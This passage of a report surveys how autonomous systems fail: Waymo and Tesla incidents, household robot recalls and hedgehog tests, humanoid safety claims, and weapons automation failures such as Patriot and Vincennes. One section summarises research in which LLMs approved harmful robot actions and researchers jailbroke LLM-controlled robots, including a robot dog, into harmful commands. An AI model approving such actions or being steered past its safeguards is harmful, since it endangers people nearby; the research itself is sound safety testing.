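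Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools while children were arriving and leaving. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, asks what standard an operator should use to decide whether to suspend service when it has proof that its software is breaking traffic laws. Koopman notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

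The best argument for keeping Waymo's cars on the road at school times is that they injure people much less often than human drivers do, and the drivers who replaced them might be worse. But that injury rate is an average over all driving, and it doesn't measure how the cars perform beside a school bus, where the software had a known fault. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said its update had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations. The district replied that it had recorded five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not have had the new version yet, because the installation took until 17 November.

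Later incidents need a different explanation. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. Its software then sent remote assistance the message "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026).

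The NTSB has not determined why the employee gave the wrong answer. Possible reasons include a poor view, a rushed decision and the wording of the question. The employee had to judge both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and a "no" to either would have released the car. Remote assistance made this outcome worse, since the car was already stationary and waiting a little longer would have done almost no harm. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how robotaxi companies use remote staff.

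Five human drivers illegally passed the same bus. Three passed before the Waymo sent its question, one passed while it was waiting for the answer, and one followed the Waymo past the bus. Education Week (2026) also describes security videos in which human drivers pass buses alongside automated vehicles. Human drivers break this law often, so Waymo's cars may break it less often per bus encountered, but nobody has published the encounter counts needed to check this.

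Another Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether a recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully installed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is not public.

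Without that total and its dates, "most" is hard to interpret. The fault was active for about 8 weeks before the correction was complete, and the query came roughly 35 school weeks later. If NHTSA had counted 100 incidents, 40 before the correction and 60 after, the weekly number would have fallen from 5 to about 1.7, even though most of the incidents came afterwards. The correction would then have helped a good deal without solving the problem, and some of the remaining incidents, like the one in January, might have had a different cause.

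Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools were closed for much of the summer and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and the police act on it.

### How slowly to drive near a school

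At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car queuing at a stop sign and run into the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost at once. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

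After the impact, the car behaved much better than Cruise's car had. It stayed where it was while a remote employee called the emergency services, and moved to the kerb only when the employee directed it there.

Waymo said the car had slowed to less than 6 mph when it hit her. Using its peer-reviewed model of human reactions, the company estimated that a fully attentive driver in the same position would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, which could easily mean a broken leg instead of a bruise. The estimate is Waymo's own, but it is plausible because a person takes longer than a computer to notice a hazard and brake.

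The comparison assumes that the human driver would also have been going 17 mph. A cautious person who saw children, a crossing guard and a line of waiting cars might have been going slower, although the posted limit was 25 mph and plenty of drivers would have been going faster. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the investigation's central question is whether the car exercised appropriate caution, given how close it was to a school at drop-off time.

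A small difference in speed could have mattered a great deal. If a car brakes with constant force, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduced the square by:

17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253

The square root of 253 is 15.9, so a car that began braking at the same point and with the same force, but from 15 mph, would have stopped before reaching the girl. This is only a rough guide, because a slower car would also have been somewhere else when she ran out. But it shows that the choice of speed still matters when a car reacts quickly.

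The crash happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. NTSB's preliminary report doesn't give the car's speed inside the zone. NHTSA said it would examine whether Waymo's cars obey posted speed limits around schools.

Waymo said the child "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind an SUV, according to School Bus Fleet. She did, and no driver could have seen her much earlier. But children often get out of queued cars outside a school in the morning, and a designer can make the software slow down where a child might appear. Doing this everywhere would make a robotaxi slow down for every parked van. No federal rule sets how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth for robotaxis, so the designer has to decide.

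### When the driver is supposed to be watching

Five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, drove into a concrete motorway divider at about 71 mph, killing its driver. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. Where the road split, Autopilot steered the car out of its lane and into the wedge of paved ground between the two branches. There was no longer a vehicle ahead, so the car accelerated towards the speed the driver had set. It gave no collision warning and didn't brake.

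NTSB's report on the crash found that the driver had probably been distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. The car checked his attention by measuring small forces on the steering wheel. In the last minute before the crash, it detected his hands for a total of 34 seconds, but not in the final 6 seconds. NTSB judged steering-wheel force a poor measure of attention because a person can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. It named Tesla's ineffective monitoring as a contributing cause. A safety barrier in front of the divider was still crushed from an earlier crash, and NTSB concluded that the driver would probably have survived if the state had repaired it.

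One crash can't show whether the driver was unusually careless. NHTSA's later investigation of Autopilot looked at 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside about half, mostly because they lacked enough data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot wasn't in use. The remaining 467 fell into these groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
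| The Tesla left the road on a slippery surface | 145 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver's own input unintentionally switched off the steering | 111 |

NHTSA concluded in April 2024 that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for what Autopilot allowed the car to do. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot appeared to play a part.

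Tesla has long told drivers that they must stay attentive and remain responsible for the car. The 211 frontal crashes can be read as support for that position, because by definition an attentive driver could have done something about them. They also support NHTSA's criticism, because a design that depends on constant attention has a problem if it does little to secure that attention. The crash in Tempe had already shown that even a paid operator could stop watching. NHTSA had no comparable count of miles driven with Autopilot on, so it couldn't establish how often supervision fails or whether drivers using Autopilot crash more than they otherwise would.

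Tesla recalled just over 2 million US cars in December 2023 to add warnings and tighten the checks on drivers. NHTSA opened a recall query four months later, partly because cars with the update had continued to crash. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. Tesla and Waymo can both send a correction to thousands or millions of cars within weeks, but finding out whether it worked has taken much longer.

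In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, into Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, which the company sells as Full Self-Driving. The agency had 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights or entering the wrong lane. A human was responsible for supervising each car, and some drivers said they had received no warning. Even a driver who is watching the road may not expect the car to pull away at a red light, and has very little time to stop it.

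### Causes and remedies compared

| Case | Failure | Cause | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | ADS did not predict a pedestrian's path or brake for her | Software discarded her movement history; Uber suppressed emergency braking and relied on an operator who was watching her phone | One death | Software keeps the history and brakes to reduce impact; second operator; attention monitoring |
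| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Car dragged a pedestrian after hitting her | Software classified the collision as a side impact and pulled over | Severe injuries | Recall of 950 cars; car stays put after similar collisions |
| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | Cars drove past buses after slowing or stopping | New prediction software triggered a rule against blocking priority vehicles | No collisions reported | Software update and recall; NHTSA is reviewing whether they worked |
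| Waymo, Austin, January 2026 | Car passed a bus after stopping correctly | Remote employee gave a wrong answer, for reasons not yet established | None | NTSB opened an investigation |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, January 2026 | Car hit a child who ran out between vehicles | SUV hid the child; whether the car was going too fast is unresolved | Minor injuries | NHTSA and NTSB opened investigations |
| Tesla, Mountain View, 2018 | Car steered into a motorway divider and the driver did not react | Limits of Autopilot's steering; distracted driver; weak attention checks | One death | Recall in 2023 added warnings and checks; NHTSA opened a query into whether they were adequate |

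## How household robots fail, and what is known of the rate

Household robots are slower and lighter than self-driving cars, and far more numerous. iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba vacuum, has sold tens of millions. But no authority collects crash reports for household robots, and manufacturers do not publish their running hours. The evidence comes from recall notices, laboratory tests, news stories and a lawsuit, which show fairly well how these robots fail but very little about how often.

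### Blades on the lawn

A robot mower usually runs with nobody watching. Its shell should keep feet away from the blades, and a sensor should stop the blades when someone lifts the machine. On the LawnBott, an early model on the US market, the blades kept spinning when the mower was lifted, and a gap at the side left room for a foot, according to the recall notice from CPSC (2008). The recall covered about 530 mowers, which had caused one minor cut.

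No national count of robot-mower injuries to people appears to exist. The US hospital sample groups them with injuries from all other powered mowers. Researchers have better data on injuries to hedgehogs, because people in several European countries had begun to blame robot mowers for cuts they found on the animals. Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, tested what happened when 18 models ran into dead hedgehogs.

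The team used 70 carcasses from Danish rehabilitation centres. They tested each mower on four, ranging from a juvenile under 200 grams to a large adult, and placed each carcass in three positions: lying with its back to the mower, lying with its belly to it, and standing face-on. There were 12 tests per model and 216 in all. The mower usually started 3 metres away so that it would reach the carcass at full speed with its blades running.

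No mower model detected a hedgehog before touching it, not even those with ultrasonic sensors or a camera. None detected the juveniles at all, but in 36 tests the animal was small enough to pass beneath the blades without visible injury. In 45 of the other 180 tests, the blades wounded the carcass, causing anything from a small puncture to a partial decapitation. In another 28, the mower drove onto the animal but did not break its skin, often because the blades had stopped.

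Seven models never wounded a carcass, including Honda's HRM 40 Live, which was tested twelve times. Another Honda, the Miimo HRM 3000, wounded a carcass in eight of nine tests. Rasmussen and colleagues looked for design features that might explain such differences, and the table shows the three with the clearest results.

| Feature | Tests with a wound, models with the feature | Tests with a wound, models without it |
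|---|---|---|
| Pivoting blades, which fold away on hitting something hard | 18 of 130 (14%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| Skid plate beneath the blades | 1 of 38 (3%) | 44 of 142 (31%) |
| Front-wheel drive | 1 of 29 (3%) | 44 of 151 (29%) |

These comparisons are weaker than they look. The statistical test treated every collision as independent, but collisions with the same model tend to end the same way. All four models with a skid plate were Husqvarnas, so the effect attributed to the plate may come from something else in Husqvarna's design. A follow-up study, *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, found that none of the technical features it examined affected the chance of injury, though larger animals fared better.

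The follow-up recommends 50 trials per model. A number of that order is reasonable because ten tests without an injury are still compatible with a true injury rate as high as 26% per collision, while fifty lower that upper limit to about 6%.

Neither study shows how many hedgehogs robot mowers injure, because nobody knows how often hedgehogs encounter the mowers. A live hedgehog can run at 50 metres a minute, and Husqvarna told the researchers that its mowers reach at most 21 to 39, depending on the model. But a frightened hedgehog often curls up instead of running. The usual advice is to mow by day, since hedgehogs are mostly active at night.

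The tests are also a reason for caution with small children. A mower that finds low obstacles by bumping into them may well bump into a toddler's hand on the grass, although neither study tested that.

### Robot vacuums underfoot

A robot vacuum's brushes and suction can catch hair, cords and loose clothing. In 2015 South Korean newspapers reported that a woman in Changwon, asleep on her floor as many South Koreans are at night, woke to find that her robot vacuum had sucked in her hair. Paramedics had to free her. Nothing in the reports suggests that a part was broken, and the vacuum was cleaning the floor as designed.

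Falls are probably a more common cause of injury, though the evidence for that is poor. A robot vacuum weighs a few kilograms and moves slowly, so a bump from one rarely does damage. But it can stop in a different place each day, because it may run out of power in a doorway or wind a cable round its wheel. Some models also stop at black carpet, which reflects too little light back to the sensor that detects stair edges. Someone used to crossing the room in the dark can then trip over the robot.

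No published estimate separates these falls from falls over ordinary vacuums, which US hospital coders file under the same product code.

### Overheating batteries

Fire is the hazard with the most usable numbers, which come from US recall notices. CPSC's *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* (2025) covers the largest of four such recalls and attributes the hazard to a charging adapter that could overheat. Another Aiper pool cleaner, the Elite Pro, could short-circuit if its owner plugged in the cord without the adapter, according to CPSC's *Aiper Elite Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled*. The incident count for that model comes from 93Q Country's *Recall alert*, a radio station's summary of the notice.

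In the other two recalls, the battery itself was at fault. Some of the pool cleaners in CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026) overheated or caught fire when they were not charging. The mowers in CPSC's *Husqvarna Recalls All-Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard* (2022) needed a software update and, if they had been used heavily, a new battery.

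| Robot | US units | Reports of overheating or fire | Reports with property damage | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiper Seagull Pro | 32,660 | 19 | 5 | None |
| Aiper Elite Pro | 22,000 | 17 | None | One minor fingertip burn |
| Wybotics S1 and Osprey 700 Max | 5,000 | 10 | 9 | None |
| Husqvarna Automower 435X and 535 | 1,400 | 5, including 2 fires | Not stated | None |

Aiper offered Elite Pro owners a free Seagull Pro as a replacement, so some households have presumably had to send back two robots.

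Household robots can also fail for reasons unrelated to robotics. Anker, the Chinese electronics company behind the eufy brand, found that some robot vacuum batteries could smoke, melt or ignite. Anker Innovations put the share at 0.07% of one production batch. Anker Japan later traced the fault to a supplier, whose workers had found badly soldered cells that they should have scrapped. Instead, they took some apart, judged them sound and reassembled them by hand. This misaligned the layers inside some of the cells, which could then short-circuit. Anker had to extend the Japanese recall to more vacuums and to a portable refrigerator that used the same batteries.

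Health Canada noted in October 2023 that Anker had received no reports of incidents in Canada. Japan publishes accident reports as they come in, under a law that covers deaths, serious injuries and fires. The Consumer Affairs Agency's March 2024 notice, *消費生活用製品の重大製品事故に係る公表について*, lists two accidents with self-propelled vacuums. Its notices from May 2024, October 2024 and September 2025 each list one more. All five accidents involved vacuums that were under recall by the time the agency published the reports. Recalls evidently leave some dangerous batteries in use, though the agency says it has not verified the details.

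Ordinary appliances with lithium-ion batteries fail in the same way. CPSC's *BISSELL Recalls Multi Reach Hand and Floor Vacuum Cleaners* lists 17 reports of smoke, including six in which the battery caught fire, and two minor burns. CPSC's *Rowenta Recalls Cordless Vacuum Cleaners* (2026) covers about 3,660 hand-held vacuums whose batteries can ignite. Unlike these vacuums, a robot returns to its charger by itself, perhaps when nobody is home to smell the smoke. Outdoor robots also need a charger that survives the weather. The docking stations in CPSC's *STIHL Incorporated Recalls Docking Stations Sold with STIHL iMOW Robotic Lawn Mowers* (2023) could short-circuit when damp. No public figures compare how often robot and hand-held vacuums catch fire, per charge or per year of use.

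### Images from inside the home

Robots with cameras can violate people's privacy as well as injure them. In December 2022 MIT Technology Review published an investigation by Eileen Guo into 15 images that robot vacuums had taken inside homes, including one of a woman on the toilet. Workers in Venezuela who labelled such images to train object-recognition software had posted them in private social media groups.

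The vacuums were development versions of a Roomba. iRobot had sent the footage to Scale AI, a data-labelling company that used contract workers, and no hacking was involved. iRobot said that it had never sold these modified machines, that each carried a label warning of video recording, and that the people who took them home had signed agreements. Several testers later told the magazine they hadn't understood that strangers would look at the pictures.

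The cameras and software worked as iRobot intended, but people mishandled the data afterwards. Because the leak came from a test programme, it doesn't show that owners of ordinary Roombas faced the same risk. It also can't be used to calculate a rate, because iRobot had shared over two million images with Scale AI and the 15 that reached a journalist are only those that somebody happened to pass on. Images can also leak through security flaws, like those in the Ecovacs and Dreame vacuums described in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Security flaws found in Ecovacs, Dreame robot vacuums*, but only if an intruder exploits them.

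### Humanoids and falling mass

A humanoid robot can topple, and its arms are strong enough to lift things. One of the first on sale to households is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. 1X (2026) says it sold its whole first-year capacity, more than 10,000 robots, within five days of the launch in October 2025, though this figure counts orders. A buyer reserves a robot with a refundable deposit of $200 towards a price of about $20,000, according to Letem světem Applem's *Humanoidní robot NEO vám uklidí byt* (2026).

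1X began full-scale production in California in April 2026 and sent the first robots to its own laboratory and to in-house home tests. In July, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, still didn't expect NEO to reach American homes until the end of the year. Humanoids of every kind remain rare. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) relays an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 had been installed worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand were actually working. Buyers had wanted most of the others for entertainment. This is one executive's guess and doesn't separate homes from factories.

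NEO, 1X's household robot, will not be fully autonomous at first. Remote operators will watch through its cameras and control it during harder tasks, while 1X collects data to train its software. Letem světem Applem reports that in some tests people partly controlled the robot during many chores, such as folding laundry. The hardware is further along, with tendon-driven hands that sense touch and control their grip, but *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) notes that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

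Any future count of injuries caused by NEO will have to record whether software or a remote operator was controlling the robot each time. A safe first year under mostly human control would also be weak evidence that the robot will be safe in a second year under software control.

The robot weighs about 30 kilograms and has a soft covering. If its centre of mass is 80 centimetres above the floor, a fall releases about 235 joules (30 × 9.8 × 0.8), as much as a 3-kilogram robot vacuum dropped from 8 metres. Only part of that energy would go into a person it landed on, and the padding would spread the blow, but the fall would still be a hazard that a vacuum on the floor doesn't pose.

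No injury from a humanoid in a private home appears to be on public record, but few homes have one. Even a trial with no injuries would only put an upper limit on the rate. Suppose 1,000 homes used a humanoid for two hours a day over 90 days and nobody got hurt. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one injury per 60,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 robots used for two hours a day would cause an injury every three days on average.

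The most detailed public claims about the danger come from a lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian company developing humanoid robots for homes. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in federal court on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says Figure fired him days after he warned executives that its robots could fracture a human skull.

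*‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the complaint, reports Gruendel's allegation that the Figure 02 robot produced more than twenty times the force at which people feel pain during impact tests. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee when it punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep. He says that Figure dropped a certification for the emergency stop, and that it removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

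Figure's spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would refute his allegations in court (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). Gruendel says he had received a raise and a good review only weeks earlier. His job performance has no bearing on how hard the robot hits. The impact tests and the damage to the refrigerator should have left records that a court can examine, but for now the account of them comes only from Gruendel's side. Press reports of the complaint mention no injury.

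### The safety standard for robots among people

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots that work close to people at home. The 2014 edition covers three types of "personal care robot": mobile servants that fetch and carry, physical assistants such as powered walking supports, and carriers that people ride. Robot vacuums and mowers generally follow standards for electrical appliances instead. The safety measures that stopped the blades in some of the hedgehog tests come from the European standard for mowers.

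The standard mostly prescribes a procedure. The manufacturer lists the hazards, including battery charging, instability and wrong autonomous decisions, and estimates how likely and how severe each one is. It removes what it can by design, for instance by fitting weaker motors, and then adds safeguards such as speed limits or an automatic stop. Riskier hazards require more reliable safeguards. Finally, the manufacturer warns users about any remaining risk.

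ISO has been revising the standard. The draft has a broader title, safety requirements for service robots, which covers machines in places such as shops and offices. With most machines, cutting the power is the safe response to a fault, but a two-legged humanoid without power falls over and may hit the person who switched it off. ISO has started a separate standard, 25785-1, for robots that must actively balance, but it concerns industrial sites. A company selling humanoids to households therefore has a general duty to deal with instability but less guidance on what counts as a safe fall.

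### Tests of robots that language models direct

Some developers now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to turn a spoken request into a robot's actions. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2025) tested several such models by giving them written descriptions of tasks and asking whether a robot should carry them out. All the models approved taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or a cane. One rated it acceptable for a robot to brandish a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers.

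These were answers on a screen, and no robot moved. But in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues tested deliberate misuse of robots under controlled conditions. They used specially worded prompts to get past the safeguards of three systems, including a commercially available robot dog, which they induced to carry out harmful commands.

Ordinary incompetence may matter more in a home. *Butter-Bench* (2025), from the company Andon Labs, tested language models controlling a robot vacuum on errands such as fetching butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people under the same conditions averaged 95%. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, so the scores are out of date, but the methods remain useful.

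None of the three studies recorded an injury, and their percentages are not injury rates. A model that always approves a harmful request causes no injury if nobody makes the request, if the robot is too weak to cause harm, or if a separate controller limits its force. Estimating a rate of harm from an approval rate would require knowing how often each of these conditions holds in real homes, which nobody has measured.

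### Dividing incidents by units sold

The Seagull Pro recall has the most units of the four in the table, so it is the best one for attempting a base rate:

19 ÷ 32,660 = 0.00058

The 19 reported incidents come to about 5.8 per 10,000 units sold, with a range of 3.5 to 9.1 after allowing for chance. The rate for property damage is about 1.5 per 10,000. No injuries were reported, so by the rule of three the upper bound for reported injuries is about 0.9 per 10,000.

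Estimating a rate per hour or per charge requires a guess about how often owners used the robots. Aiper sold them between March 2023 and May 2024 and recalled them in March 2025. If sales were steady, the average robot had been owned for about 17 months by the recall, for a total of roughly 46,000 robot-years. The incidents happened during charging, so a rate per charge is the natural measure. If owners charged the robot 12 times a year, there was one incident per 29,000 charges. If they charged it 180 times a year, there was one per 438,000. Both frequencies are plausible for a pool cleaner, and the resulting rates differ by a factor of 15.

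Husqvarna's recall shows how much use can vary between products. Only mowers with more than 1,200 charging cycles qualified for a new battery. The first buyers had owned theirs for less than two years, so even the oldest mowers had to average about 1.7 charges a day, winters included. The recall's five reports among 1,400 units come to 36 per 10,000, six times the Seagull Pro's figure, but the mower might easily have been safer per charge.

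The count of incidents is also incomplete, because it includes only those reported to the company, and an owner who finds a melted adapter may just throw it away. If one owner in four made a report, the true number was 76. But this model was bad enough to be recalled, so 5.8 per 10,000 is probably far too high for the average robot pool cleaner.

Data are also lacking for comparing household robots with ordinary machines. Harris and colleagues (2018), in *Lawn mower injuries presenting to the emergency department*, estimated about 85,000 such injuries a year in the United States from 2005 to 2015. Robot mowers presumably account for very little of that total, if only because few American households had one in those years. Nobody has published a comparable figure for robot mowers, or the number of hours that robot or ordinary mowers are used.

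Recalls allow a cruder comparison. CPSC and the manufacturer Ryobi had earlier recalled 20,000 walk-behind mowers because the starter button could stick in the "on" position. Ryobi knew of nine cut fingers, or 4.5 per 10,000 mowers. The LawnBott recall involved one cut among 530 mowers, or 19 per 10,000, but the 95% interval for that rate is 0.5 to 105. The rates are too uncertain to show which type of mower is more dangerous, and the two recalls also involved different faults.

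No published injury count separates robot vacuums from other vacuums. Deaths are on record for industrial robots, which work in a very different setting. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years, found through a keyword search of federal records of workplace deaths. Most involved fixed machines, typically arms far stronger than anything sold for the home, and some of the victims were doing maintenance within reach of them.

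## How weapons with autonomous functions fail

A weapon fails when it hits something its commanders didn't mean to hit or lets an attacker through. An injury alone doesn't show failure, because weapons are meant to cause harm. Most of the well-documented failures involve air-defence systems, which armed forces automated decades ago. In nearly all of these cases, a person could have prevented the shot. Only a few reported attacks involve weapons that selected their own targets with nobody able to intervene, and most of what is known about those attacks comes from one side in a war.

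### A missile the battery missed

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery was guarding the area but did not fire. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, reports that Army investigators blamed a timing error that grew the longer the battery's computer ran.

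The computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, by which time the error had reached:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time. After the radar first detected an object, the software calculated where it should appear next and checked only that patch of sky. The error had shifted the patch so far that the Scud was outside it.

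Technical specialists already knew about the problem and had written a patch. They gave it low priority, according to Ding, because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

This failure killed far more people than the Patriot's best-known mistakes, which killed three people twelve years later. People who worry about autonomous weapons seldom mean this kind of failure, in which the weapon does nothing.

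### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the US Army, on and off, since the late 1970s.

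Safeguard's computer could safely control most of the fight because little else would be flying where it fired. Patriot guards lower and much busier airspace, and when the Army introduced it in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews switched to automatic against Scuds in 1991 because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to work through each engagement. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Hawley says the Army was so pleased with Patriot after the war that it stopped questioning the system.

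On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both airmen. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the battery's crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence. A British board of inquiry considered the classification criteria too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of only those Iraq was likely to have.

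A second safeguard, the IFF (identification friend or foe) transponder, should have caught the mistake. Military aircraft carry this device, which answers a coded radio signal with a code of its own. The British board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power. The battery also lacked one set of codes because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to recognise generic threats but given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

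Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status, which gave people time to check again.

On 2 April, interference between radars led a battery to report another ballistic missile when there was none. The tactical director, the officer supervising several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for a possible shot, but either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

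These two shootdowns are the standard examples of automation bias in weapons crews, but the term fits the Tornado case better than the F/A-18 case. The Tornado's crew accepted a wrong label that they had the authority to reject. In the F/A-18 case, everyone also believed the false missile was real, but the tactical director never decided to fire at it. He gave an order that had a different effect in automatic mode, an error designers call mode confusion. More scepticism about the radar would have helped in both cases, but a clearer display of the batteries' mode might have been enough to save the F/A-18.

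An Army board recommended officially reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. After 1991, the Army had used less experienced Patriot crews and given them less training. In 2004 a general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

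A crew's reasonable trust in the software can also lead to disaster, because real missiles are far rarer than friendly aircraft. Suppose that 20 enemy missiles and 40,000 friendly flights pass a set of batteries during a campaign. The software recognises every missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It will then produce 24 missile warnings, 4 of them for friendly aircraft. A crew that has seen the software classify thousands of objects correctly has good reason to think it almost never errs, yet one in six of its missile warnings is false. The crew needs to know how often warnings are false, but can't learn this from routine operation because almost nothing sets off a warning.

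After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled the airspace, barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This prevented more accidents, but it would have left little time to stop a ballistic missile if Iraq had fired another. The Army later added checks on firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley judged that training still fell short of what research recommended for such complex work. He is not a neutral source, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode as early as 1992. But a senior specialist on the Army's own investigation told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

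### Correct data, wrong conclusion

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that also served military aircraft. Crew members mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them. The captain authorised the firing of two missiles about seven minutes after take-off.

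The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly. Its recordings showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder code, while men in the control room reported that it was descending towards the ship. The Navy's investigators concluded that the system had worked as designed. They blamed stress and what they called scenario fulfilment, in which people who expect an attack interpret new information as signs of one.

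This understates the equipment's role. The large displays in front of the captain showed where an aircraft was but not whether it was climbing or descending. To find that out, someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller screen during a gun battle. Some later analysts also point to the track numbers that Aegis gave to aircraft. The airliner's number changed during the encounter, and its old number passed to a distant US aircraft that was descending. A crew member who looked up the old number would have read out the US aircraft's data instead of the airliner's.

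Ding would count this as a software failure even if Aegis met all its written requirements, because it didn't meet its users' needs. That definition is useful for preventing accidents, but it makes software failures harder to count, because almost any operator's mistake could be blamed on a screen that could have been clearer.

In the Vincennes case, people identified the target and decided to fire, so the engagement was not autonomous. It is relevant because armed forces now rely on the same kind of human supervision to catch a machine's errors. A more recent case suggests that the problem was not limited to 1980s equipment. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a Navy F/A-18F for a threat and shot it down as it prepared to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down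 US F-15s*. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

### Guns that hit the wrong thing

The Phalanx, the anti-missile gun on warships, has several times hit something its crew wanted to protect. On 25 February 1991, Iraq fired an anti-ship missile towards a group of allied warships. The battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses a missile's radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. A few of its rounds hit the Missouri but killed nobody.

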